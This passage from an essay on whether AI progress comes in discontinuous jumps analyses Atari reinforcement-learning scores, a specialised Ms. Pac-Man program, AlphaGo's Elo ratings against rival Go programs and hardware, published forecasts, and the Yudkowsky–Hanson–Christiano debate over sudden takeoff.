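Tomasik agreed with Yudkowsky that a new general tool can sometimes make specialised ones obsolete all at once. But he doubted that Atari was a good example, because nobody had been under intense pressure to perform well on most of the games before DeepMind tried. He argued that specialised programs could do well too if anyone cared enough to develop them. His example was Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. DQN had scored 2,311 points in that game, only 13% on the human-normalised scale.

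In 2017 van Seijen and colleagues at Microsoft Maluuba, a research laboratory in Montreal, built a program that scored 25,304. The human tester had scored 15,693, and the best general-purpose program by then had reached 6,673.

Hand-written code located Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts, the fruit and the pellets, so their program did not have to interpret raw pixels. The program treated every object as a separate problem. For each place in the maze, it learned a small table that gave each move a value between 0 and 1, based on how well the move helped to reach that place. If the place held a pellet, the program multiplied these values by the pellet's 10 points. If it held a ghost, the program multiplied them by a large negative number. It then added up each move's results for all objects and chose the move with the highest total.

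For example, suppose a move has a value of 0.9 for reaching a pellet and 0.02 for reaching a ghost. With the researchers' first ghost weight, −1,000, the total is (0.9 × 10) − (0.02 × 1,000) = −11, so the program avoids the move. It avoided ghosts so strongly that it struggled to finish levels when only a few pellets remained. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the points and reducing the ghost weight to −10.

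Splitting the problem made it much smaller. The whole screen has around $10^{77}$ possible states, while each table covers only about a thousand. The final program used nearly 1,800 tables and no deep network. Van Seijen and colleagues also gave the object locations to A3C, a newer deep reinforcement learning method, and its score rose only from 2,168 to 2,423. The gain therefore came from knowing how to divide up the rewards, and the general programs had not been held back by having to recognise objects.

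The team also reported a score of 999,990, the maximum the game can display, but this deserves much less weight because the program relied on memorisation. It recorded every sequence of moves that completed a level without Ms. Pac-Man dying, and repeated it when the same level came up again. Researchers usually guard against this with a short random delay at the start, but the delay has no effect in Ms. Pac-Man because the game's own opening pause is longer. The ordinary version of the program still scored 23,770 when the team started it from varied positions taken from human play, so its score of 25,304 did not depend on memorisation.

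So Tomasik was right that concentrated work on one game could beat DQN by a wide margin. But the Ms. Pac-Man program came two years after the *Nature* paper and played only one game, so it does not show that specialists could have matched DQN across 49 games, or what they would have achieved before 2013 if they had tried. Its success also shows that knowledge of a particular game was still useful in 2017, whereas Yudkowsky's account would suggest that general learning had already made such knowledge worthless.

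Tomasik also replied that DQN had clear limits, and that researchers overcame them with small tweaks. For instance, DQN scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, and later programs did better by adding a form of "curiosity" that rewards exploration. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported a program that beat the human baseline in all 57 games of a larger set. However, these later improvements don't show that DQN itself was a small improvement, since we would also expect a period of refinement after a breakthrough.

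### Games and the world

Goertzel's main doubt was about the games rather than the size of the gain. He thought they were so constrained that a program could master them while ignoring things that matter everywhere else. DeepMind could have tuned DQN to "games of this type" even if it had not tuned it to each game. He wanted to see a system cope with new domains, not only with new games in a domain people had already configured it for.

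The details of DQN give Goertzel some support. Its designers adapted the way it processes frames to Atari's flickering objects, and the way it handles rewards to the games' widely differing scores. These choices worked on many games that DeepMind had not used for tuning, which is evidence of generality. But all those games share a screen size, a joystick and a running score. It is reasonable to describe the 49 games either as a "diverse array", as DeepMind did, or as a single narrow domain, as Goertzel did.

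Schmidhuber raised a more specific objection, telling Communications of the ACM that in the games where deep reinforcement learning had succeeded, the current input contains everything needed to choose the next move, whereas a person or robot sees only a tiny part of the world and has to remember the rest. In some Atari games, the current input is not enough. Montezuma's Revenge shows one room at a time, and DQN failed at it, though the scarcity of rewards is enough to explain the failure. DQN's memory of the current game went back only four images, so it could not have used anything it saw a minute earlier.

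Tomasik added that games allow few actions. DQN chose among at most 18 at a time, but a program that prints a string of fewer than 50 letters has more options than there are atoms in the observable universe. There are about $10^{84}$ such strings if upper- and lower-case letters are counted separately.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts a whole string as one action but an Atari game as thousands. At 15 decisions a second, five minutes of play contain 4,500 choices, and the number of possible sequences has more than 5,600 digits. DQN never had to consider them all because it chose one action at a time. A program that writes text can likewise choose one letter at a time. A task's difficulty depends less on the number of possible plans than on whether the program can learn which small steps were good. Atari games make this easier by changing the score often, at least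 in the games where DQN did well.

An agent in the emulator can also make mistakes with little consequence and gather plenty of experience, whereas experience in a factory is expensive. Itamar Arel, whose company was trying to apply deep reinforcement learning in industry, told Communications of the ACM that robots in a smartphone factory have to learn a new design within days.

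## AlphaGo and the trend in computer Go, 2006 to 2017

A leap is easier to measure in Go than on Atari, because Go programs had been playing each other and ranked human players for many years before DeepMind started working on the game. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Two years later, a version called AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than any human. The ratings show a jump, but its size depends on which version of AlphaGo we compare with which rival, and on the hardware each one used.

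### Ranks, Elo ratings and tree search

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 intersections, and each tries to control more territory than the other. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have their own ranks, from 1 to 9 dan, which are closer together in strength than amateur ranks. A weaker player can take a handicap, which means starting with extra stones. Many programs earned amateur ranks by playing people online on the KGS Go Server.

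Elo ratings are a finer scale that depends only on who beats whom. The difference between two ratings $R$ gives the probability that one player beats the other:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 76% of games, and a lead of 400 about 91%. The AlphaGo paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), equates 230 points with roughly one amateur dan on KGS. Unlike the human-normalised score, an Elo rating does not depend on how well one tester played.

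Go was harder for computers than chess. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Chess programs look ahead and score the positions they reach, but nobody knew how to write a good scoring formula for Go, where one extra stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. Learning from self-play, as TD-Gammon had, did not solve the problem either. NeuroGo, a 1990s program that learned this way, reached only about 13 kyu on the full board, according to *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014).

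*Monte Carlo tree search*, which dates from 2006, plays thousands of quick imaginary games from the current position and records how each move turned out, so it needs no scoring formula. Each game begins by following positions already in the program's records, which form a tree. When the game reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree and finishes the game with random or nearly random moves. It then updates the record of every move it made inside the tree. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

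While it is inside the tree, the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, give the most common rule, which is to choose the move with the highest value of

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried the move there, and $r(s,a)$ is the number of those games the program won. Suppose after 100 games the program has won 48 of 80 with one move and 10 of 20 with another. With $c = 1$, the first move scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and the second 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries the second move next, despite its lower win rate. As a move's count grows, its bonus shrinks and its win rate matters more.

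### From tree search to move-predicting networks

Tree search brought rapid progress. *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a blog post by an amateur player, lists the KGS rank of a program called Zen as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Progress then slowed, and by the time of the AlphaGo paper, the best rank either Zen or its commercial rival Crazy Stone had reached was 6 dan.

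Over a longer period, Go programs improved fairly steadily. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that they took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, though the early ratings are mostly informed guesses. Computing power and effort both grew over that time. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a few amateurs wrote the early programs, but from about 1990 more and more programmers worked on them full time, often in teams.

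In December 2014, two groups independently reported that deep convolutional networks could predict the moves of strong human players. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, predicted 44% of moves correctly. Maddison and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, reached 55% with a 12-layer network trained on 160,000 games from KGS. Some of the strongest earlier programs had predicted 35% to 39% correctly.

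Maddison and colleagues' network could play without any search, by choosing the move to which it gave the highest probability. It won 97% of its games against GnuGo, a program that predates tree search. Against Pachi, a good tree-search program, it won 47% when Pachi simulated 10,000 games per move, but only 11% when Pachi simulated 100,000.

Their tests of smaller networks show how the same improvement can be modest on one measure and large on another. A three-layer network predicted 37.5% of moves and beat GnuGo in 3.4% of games, while the 12-layer network predicted 55.2% and beat it in 97.2%. An improvement of about 18 percentage points in prediction therefore corresponded to a gain of about 1,200 Elo points in play.

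In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) took the approach further with Facebook's program, darkforest, training its network to predict the next three moves instead of one. The network was only about 2 percentage points better than Maddison's at predicting the next move, but it won 73% of its games against the stronger setting of Pachi. Darkforest's best version held a rank of 3 dan on KGS without search, and 5 dan with tree search and 44 graphics processors. A larger version came third in a tournament in January 2016, and Tian and Zhu report that it would have come first if a time-management bug had not made it lose a game it was winning against Zen.

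Brundage (2016) points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that an experimental version of Zen, which also reportedly used neural networks, was briefly ranked around 7 dan that month. So at least two other teams were combining networks with tree search when DeepMind announced AlphaGo in late January.

### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo's main addition was a network that judged positions. DeepMind trained its networks in three stages, each using 50 graphics processors.

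DeepMind first trained a *policy network* of 13 layers to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from KGS. After three weeks of training, the network predicted 57% of moves correctly. A copy of it then played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself in one day, and DeepMind adjusted the copy's weights with REINFORCE, a method Williams published in 1992. The return was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Afterwards the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, and without search it won 85% of its games against Pachi.

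Finally, DeepMind trained a *value network* to predict the winner from a single position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because consecutive positions differ by only one stone and share the same outcome. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the network now predicted new games almost as well as the training games. This stage took a week.

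During a match, AlphaGo ran a tree search. At each step, the search tried the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move and $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus led the search to start with moves a strong human might play. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

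The policy network trained only to imitate people worked better in AlphaGo's search than the one improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Reinforcement learning therefore helped AlphaGo mainly through the value network, which learned from games played by the improved policy network.

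On one machine with eight graphics processors, the full AlphaGo program had a rating of 2,890, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone. Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating to 2,416, so that network accounted for 474 points of the 961-point lead, or about half. The reduced version, which combined a policy network with tree search much like the program Facebook was building, was still 487 points ahead of Crazy Stone.

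DeepMind ran AlphaGo on many machines, with 176 graphics processors in total, for the match against Fan Hui. AlphaGo won all five formal games but lost two of five faster, informal ones. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016.

### Holding hardware, data and effort level

Miles Brundage, who was studying how to measure AI progress, published his analysis the day before the match against Lee Sedol began. He argued that comparing Crazy Stone with AlphaGo running on a huge cluster confused how well programs play with modest computing resources with how well they play with massive ones. The AlphaGo paper made it possible to separate the two because DeepMind had tested the same program on different hardware. The last column below converts AlphaGo's lead into years of progress at 200 Elo points a year. That is roughly the earlier rate,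 according to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the later dispute.

| Graphics processors | AlphaGo's rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,181 | 252 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2,738 | 809 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2,890 | 961 | 4.8 |
| 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 | 6.1 |
| 280 | 3,168 | 1,239 | 6.2 |

Brundage emphasised the top row. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no better than the newest Zen. A 252-point lead corresponds to winning 81% of games, or about one dan.

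But the top row is a poor basis for comparing algorithms. Adding a second graphics processor raised the rating by 557 points, more than the next 278 processors combined, probably because 40 search threads had been sharing one processor that had to run both networks and couldn't evaluate positions fast enough. With two processors, AlphaGo was rated 809 points above Crazy Stone. The ratings are only roughly comparable, since AlphaGo had two seconds per move in the hardware tests and Crazy Stone had five in the tournament that produced its rating.

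Crazy Stone did not use graphics processors, so darkforest is a better comparison, as Brundage suggested. Darkforest used 44 of them and took 13 seconds per move, yet its KGS rank was one dan below the best rank Crazy Stone and Zen had reached. AlphaGo with eight graphics processors was about four dan above Crazy Stone. Levelling the hardware therefore removes the 250 points that separate AlphaGo on 8 processors from AlphaGo on 176, but leaves a lead of about four dan.

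Brundage also wondered how much AlphaGo owed to its large collection of human games. But Tian and Zhu at Facebook had similar data, with about 145,000 training games from KGS to DeepMind's 160,000, and they also trained on professional games. DeepMind's distinctive data were the 30 million self-play games used to train the value network, which any team with enough computing power could have generated.

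Differences in effort are harder to adjust for. By Brundage's count, DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on darkforest. Some of DeepMind's team, including David Silver and Aja Huang, were already experts in computer Go. A larger team at Facebook might well have built a value network, but there is no way to calculate how many Elo points AlphaGo gained from DeepMind's extra staff. Brundage concluded only that people should be slightly less impressed by the size and suddenness of AlphaGo's success.

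The later progress of AlphaGo's rivals is another measure of its lead. In mid-2016 Zen beat a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap, a first for a commercially available program according to Uberdude in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*. In August 2017 Zen and another program, Leela, played two professionals without a handicap, and each side won one game, according to computer-go.info. Rivals thus reached even games with professionals not quite two years after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. This is much less than the four to six years in the table, but their developers could read DeepMind's paper, which described the value network in detail.

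### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without human games. DeepMind (2017) reported that it started from random play, trained only against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

It used a single network to suggest moves and predict the winner. In each position of a training game, the program ran a tree search guided by this network. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the positions that follow it score well, so the search devotes 60% of its simulations to that move. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 60%. It also adjusts the network's prediction of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network makes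 the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber of University College London developed almost the same method independently and called it *expert iteration*. Their "expert" is a slow tree search, and their "apprentice" is a fast network that learns to imitate it. They published a first version, without a value network, after DeepMind had submitted its paper on AlphaGo Zero but before that paper came out.

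They tested expert iteration on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Adding a trained policy network to a plain tree search made each search take twice as long, but the combined program won 97% of games against the original. The plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Expert iteration also learned faster than REINFORCE from the same starting network and reached a higher level of play. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move, and 59% when MoHex used 100,000.

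Since two groups had the idea at almost the same time, AlphaGo Zero's success did not depend on an insight that only DeepMind could have had. But Anthony and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation for training as they did. Their 75% win rate against MoHex 1.0 is equivalent to a lead of about 190 Elo points. MoHex 2.0, which they could not obtain for testing, was about 250 points better than 1.0 on a slightly larger board, so their method did not clearly beat the best existing Hex program. Because Go and Hex are different games, this comparison cannot show exactly how much the extra computation contributed, but it suggests that the new algorithm alone would not have produced a leap.

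*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) rates the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, at 5,185. Ratings this high are less trustworthy because they depend on games between closely related programs, which tend to exaggerate differences in strength. A score of 100–0 doesn't confirm an enormous gap either, since a program only 700 points ahead would have about a one in six chance of winning 100 games in a row.

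### Forecasts made beforehand

According to the AlphaGo paper, people had thought a program able to beat a professional was at least a decade away. Some experts had said so, but recorded forecasts varied widely.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast for the best human level or beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 |
| A player on a Go forum | 2011 | About 2021 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 |
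| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling | Early 2015 | 2020 at the latest |

Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength up to 2011 and missed the date of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol by only a year. The forum player made a looser guess in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, impressed that Zen had reached 1 dan only about two years earlier. Coulom had written the Go program Crazy Stone. The philosopher Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if this continued. Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, gave five years as his maximum when Brundage asked him at a conference.

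Yamashita's nearly correct forecast is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems, because a slowdown and a later jump roughly cancelled out. After 2011, Go programs fell behind the trend he had extended, and Brundage notes that anyone who repeated the calculation in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later date. AlphaGo then caught up with the trend and passed it.

Coulom based his estimate on deep knowledge of tree search, but he gave it before the move-predicting networks of December 2014. Bowling gave his afterwards, which may be part of the reason it was shorter. Alex Champandard recalled that game AI specialists at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone similar could speed up progress in Go. None of the dated forecasts seems to have allowed for such an effort.

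News of the Fan Hui match quickly led forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to raise their odds sharply on a Go question about 2016. The earlier low odds do not prove that they thought success was far off, since someone who expected it in 2018 would also have given a low probability for 2016. By the eve of the match against Lee Sedol, forecasters gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning on Metaculus and 65% on another site, Good Judgment Open. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February.

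Brundage also thought AlphaGo had a very good chance. He extended DeepMind's hardware results to about five minutes of thinking per move and got a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's. He expected improvements in the algorithm to raise the rating further.

People later disagreed about this record. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee, and that he had not disagreed with them at the time. Others pointed to the published odds of 64% and 65%. He replied that those figures included everyone who used the sites, and that he remembered the superforecasters giving lower ones. Nobody settled the point, but the published odds suggest that for most forecasters the big surprise was Fan Hui's defeat rather than Lee's.

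### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano on the jump

Yudkowsky used Go to argue that gradual progress in methods does not guarantee gradual progress in results. In a passage that Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes, he wrote that AlphaGo contained very little new AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Its technical precursors would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength.

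The ratings mostly support him. Tree search, REINFORCE and move-predicting networks all existed by the end of 2014, yet a year later AlphaGo was about four dan ahead of every other program on comparable hardware. But a graph of the best program each year leaves out some of the warning signs. Neural networks playing without search lost to Pachi's stronger setting in 2014 and beat it in 2015, and Darkforest rose two or three dan within a few months. These network-based programs were improving much faster than the leading ones but had not yet overtaken them. Plotting their strength separately would have given reason to expect a break in the trend, though probably not one this large.

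In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky applied the argument to his debate with Hanson about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system rapidly outstrips the rest of the world. He emphasized that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and become stronger. Go programs had gone in two years from never coming close to beating a professional to being far superhuman, without any AI system redesigning itself. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

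Hanson's description of the two years is fair. Before AlphaGo, the best programs needed a handicap of several stones against professionals. With four stones, Darkforest won one game and lost one against a 6-dan professional. AlphaGo Zero showed that a general method did not need the specialised knowledge he had expected to matter, at least in a game with fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly.

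Hanson replied that a Go program is a narrow product. A small team sometimes greatly improves a single product, such as a washing machine or a piece of software, but a nation's economy depends on so many products that one innovation hardly affects it. Even among products, he argued, most value comes from many small improvements, and large ones are rare. He thought an AI that could do most economically useful work as well as a person would be more like a nation's economy than a single product. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple and powerful tool, like sorting algorithms, and expected general AI to need complicated combinations of many tools.

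Elo ratings can test part of this. A reader of Hanson's blog gave the example of Arimaa, a board game designed to be difficult for computers. The program that finally beat the best human players had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and the rest were small. Hanson considers this pattern normal. In AlphaGo, the value network alone was worth 474 points, so progress in Go was much lumpier than in Arimaa. But Hanson had allowed for occasional lumps in narrow products, and a Go program's rating is almost no evidence of how many separate tools general AI will need. The evidence favours Yudkowsky on Go but does little to settle their main disagreement.

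Christiano argued that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump, in a September 2021 conversation that the two published with Cotra as a transcript. He said that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and that AlphaGo was only slightly ahead of schedule in beating the best humans. He initially estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about six years ahead of trend after allowing for its extra computing power.

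Yudkowsky objected to measuring in stones, which he suspected might make the jump look smaller than Elo ratings would. Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and redid the calculation in Elo. He put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and something for inflated ratings, which left seven to nine, but his final best guess was about ten.

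DeepMind's handicap games help check how many rating points a stone is worth. Under its rules, four handicap stones amounted to three free moves, which raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points and Zen's by 525. One free move was therefore worth about 175 to 200 points, not far from the 230 that the AlphaGo paper equates with one dan. Yudkowsky's worry was largely unfounded for programs of that strength, although these games cannot show what a stone is worth at AlphaGo Zero's level.

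The starting year matters more. If we start from Crazy Stone's 1,929 in 2015 instead of the best program of 2012, AlphaGo Zero's lead of 3,256 points amounts to about 16 years of progress in two years, which puts it 14 years ahead of schedule. The result is higher because programs had hardly improved between 2012 and 2015. Before any allowance for hardware, AlphaGo Zero would count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' ten-year standard in both calculations, but the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui would not, because its lead was only about six years.

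So Christiano's own arithmetic undermined his claim that Yudkowsky was exaggerating, and he acknowledged that ten years was "just a lot bigger than" five. His other argument, that rapid progress in Go was possible because so few people had invested in it, holds up better. Before DeepMind's project, the best programs came from very small teams, and nobody is known to have used anything like 176 graphics processors to play a game of Go. A large company could therefore outspend the whole field at little cost to itself.

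This explains the jump, but the jump was still large. A forecaster in 2014 who saw only the ratings would have expected about one dan a year, as Bostrom did. To do better, they would have had to consider how much stronger the programs could become if someone with Google's resources worked on them, the question Champandard's colleagues had discussed. Christiano expects such jumps to be rarer in fields where many well-funded groups already compete, but Go before 2016 was not such a field, so its ratings cannot test his prediction.

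## Atari after DQN, 2016 to 2026

There were too few Atari scores before DQN to show a trend, but afterwards the games became one of the most widely used tests in deep reinforcement learning. Researchers settled on a standard set of 57 games. DQN's median human-normalised score on them is 79%, and by 2020 the best median had passed 2,000%. Because many groups used the same measure, we can check how smoothly the scores rose and whether anyone could have predicted them.

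### Brundage's forecasts

In April 2016, a month after his analysis of AlphaGo, Miles Brundage plotted the best mean and median Atari scores so far. He extended each trend as a straight line and as an exponential curve. In May he predicted that the best median would reach 190% to 250% by the end of the year. In January 2017 Brundage wrote that the medians in two new DeepMind papers were near the bottom and the top of that range. He suspected that the median was growing exponentially and made new forecasts for the end of 2017. The table shows how Brundage scored those forecasts in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). A3C, in the last row, is a DeepMind method from 2016.

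| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best median between 300% and 500% | 80% | True (434%) |
| Best median between 400% and 500% | 60% | True (434%) |
| Best mean between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True |
| A program scores above 120% in Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False |
| A program matches A3C's score with 5% of its data | 70% | True |

The 434% came from Ape-X, which Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018) describe in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*. Ape-X runs 360 copies of a game at once, each on its own processor core and with a different rate of random exploration. The copies send their experience to one shared memory. A single learner on a graphics processor trains on that memory, favouring the steps where its predictions were most wrong. In five days, Ape-X went through 22.8 billion frames of each game, or about 12 years of play.

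| Program | Median score | Frames per game | Hardware per game | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 200 million | 1 graphics processor | 9.5 days |
| Rainbow | 223% | 200 million | 1 graphics processor | 10 days |
| Ape-X | 434% | 22.8 billion | 1 graphics processor, 376 ordinary cores | 5 days |

Rainbow, from October 2017, was the best program that used resources comparable to those of 2016, but its score of 223% was well below the range Brundage had forecast. Marc Bellemare, who had led the work on the Atari benchmark, helped Brundage judge the results. He thought all three forecasts about median and mean scores would have failed if only programs with equal computing power counted. In his view, comparing Ape-X with earlier programs partly measured "the availability of resources to AI researchers".

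The 2016 forecast has a similar weakness. Brundage predicted a best median score of 190% to 250%. In his later review, he put that year's best median at about 150% for programs that used the same settings in every game and about 250% for programs tuned to each game separately, so his forecast was too high unless tuned programs count.

The forecast about A3C was hard to score because nobody had clearly reported how much data A3C used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames, which meant Rainbow had needed 7% or 8% as much data and the forecast had narrowly failed. After comparing several papers, he raised his estimate to about a billion frames, which meant the forecast had come true.

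Brundage had based his forecast for Montezuma's Revenge on the views of a few optimistic experts. One run of a 2016 program had scored well over 120%, but its other runs did not match that score. He noticed that his forecasts from numerical trends had done better than those he based on expert opinion or on how fashionable a topic was.

Brundage graded all twelve of his 2017 forecasts, including some about Go and speech recognition, with a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22. If the three forecasts that depended on extra resources count as false, he scored 0.31, worse than saying 50% every time.

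His extrapolation still forecast the headline number well. The earlier trend already included some growth in resources, so by extending it he implicitly predicted that someone would devote far more resources to Atari, as DeepMind did. The 434% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the algorithms had improved.

### Six improvements in one program

Rainbow shows the progress in methods more clearly, because it used as many frames as DQN and the same kind of hardware. It combined six changes to DQN that researchers had developed separately:

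- *Double Q-learning* reduces DQN's overestimates. The current network picks the best next action, but the target network supplies that action's value, so a lucky error in one network is less likely to inflate the target.
- *Prioritised replay* picks stored steps more often if the network's last prediction for them was badly wrong.
- A *dueling network* estimates how good the situation is and, separately, how much better or worse each action is than average.
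- *Multi-step learning* adds up several real rewards before it relies on an estimate. Rainbow used three. If a reward arrives after 20 steps, a table-based learner then needs seven runs along the same path to pass its value back to the start, instead of 20.
- *Distributional learning* predicts the probabilities of different returns. A certain 5 points and an even chance of 0 or 10 have the same average, but this method can tell them apart.
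- *Noisy networks* explore by adding random noise to some of the network's weights. The network learns how much noise to use in different situations, whereas DQN takes random actions at a fixed rate.

*Rainbow* reports the median for programs with one or two of these changes and the effect of removing each change from the full program.

| Change | Median of a DQN with this change | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
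|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | 117% | Little difference |
| Prioritised replay | 140%, with double Q-learning | Large drop |
| Dueling network | 151%, with double Q-learning | No significant difference |
| Multi-step learning | – | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | 164% | Smaller drop, only after 40 million frames |
| Noisy networks | 118% | Drop overall, but gains in some games |

The full program did better than the versions without prioritised replay or multi-step learning in 53 of the 57 games. Removing double Q-learning made little difference, although adding it alone to DQN had raised the median from 79% to 117%. The researchers' explanation is that Rainbow's distribution only covers returns between −10 and 10, and the real returns were often higher. Rainbow therefore tended to underestimate returns, which may have cancelled the overestimates that double Q-learning was meant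 to correct.

So an improvement can be valuable when it appears and nearly redundant two years later. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains from the five changes with a median in the table add up to 219 percentage points, if we measure prioritised replay and dueling networks from the double Q-learning score they built on. Rainbow combined all five with multi-step learning but gained only 144 points over DQN. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets the changes as repairs for different faults in DQN, and notes that they interacted differently in later experiments on smaller tests.

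Several of these ideas were old, like those in DQN itself. Multi-step targets go back to Sutton's 1988 work, prioritised replay extends a method from 1993, and double Q-learning dates from 2010. Distributional learning and noisy networks were new in their 2017 form.

Combined in Rainbow, they matched DQN's best median after 7 million frames, or less than ten hours of training. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, noted that Rainbow reached a median of 100% after about 18 million frames, whereas distributional DQN needed 70 million and the original DQN never reached it. Irpan was still disappointed, because 18 million frames are about 83 hours of play and most people pick up an Atari game within minutes.

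Ape-X used only four of Rainbow's six changes and still scored almost twice as high. In tests on six games, Horgan and colleagues varied the number of game copies from 8 to 256 while keeping the learner's number of updates fixed. Scores rose consistently with the number of copies, so more experience, gathered with a wider range of exploration, helped even without more training.

### From Ape-X to Agent57

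The largest jump in the median came with R2D2, which DeepMind published in September 2018, six months after the Ape-X paper. R2D2 combined many game copies with a *recurrent* network, which carries information forward from step to step and so gave it a longer memory than DQN's four images. In later runs by Puigdomènech and colleagues, R2D2's median was 1,936%.

R2D2 was about 12.5 years ahead of the linear trend in the best median from DQN to Ape-X, but only about 2.2 years ahead of the exponential trend. The exponential curve fits the earlier record better, so R2D2's result is a clear jump but probably not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. More data is unlikely to explain most of the jump, because R2D2 used only about 1.6 times as many frames as Ape-X.

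A median of 1,936% is also hard to interpret, because in a game that lasts as long as the player survives, a small improvement in skill may raise the score enormously.

Meanwhile, scores in some games had hardly improved. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, had a median score of 2,382% but did no better than random play in Venture. Agent57, which Puigdomènech and colleagues presented in March 2020, was the first program to beat the human baseline in all 57 games.

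| Program | Median score | Games above the human baseline | 5th percentile of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 1,936% | 52 | 50% |
| MuZero | 2,382% | 51 | 0% |
| Agent57 | 1,933% | 57 | 117% |

Agent57 trains a family of 32 policies for each game. It adds a bonus to the game's own points for reaching situations it has not seen before, and each policy weights this bonus differently. The bonus helps in games where points are rare, like Montezuma's Revenge. A separate part of the program tracks which policies have been earning the most points and uses those more often.

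The policies also have different discount rates. In Skiing, the player gets a score only at the end of the run, with a penalty for every gate missed along the way. At DQN's rate of 0.99, a reward 1,000 decisions away counts for about 0.00004 of its value, so the penalty for missing an early gate has almost no effect on what the program learns to do there. At 0.9999, Agent57's highest rate, the same reward counts for about 0.9 of its value.

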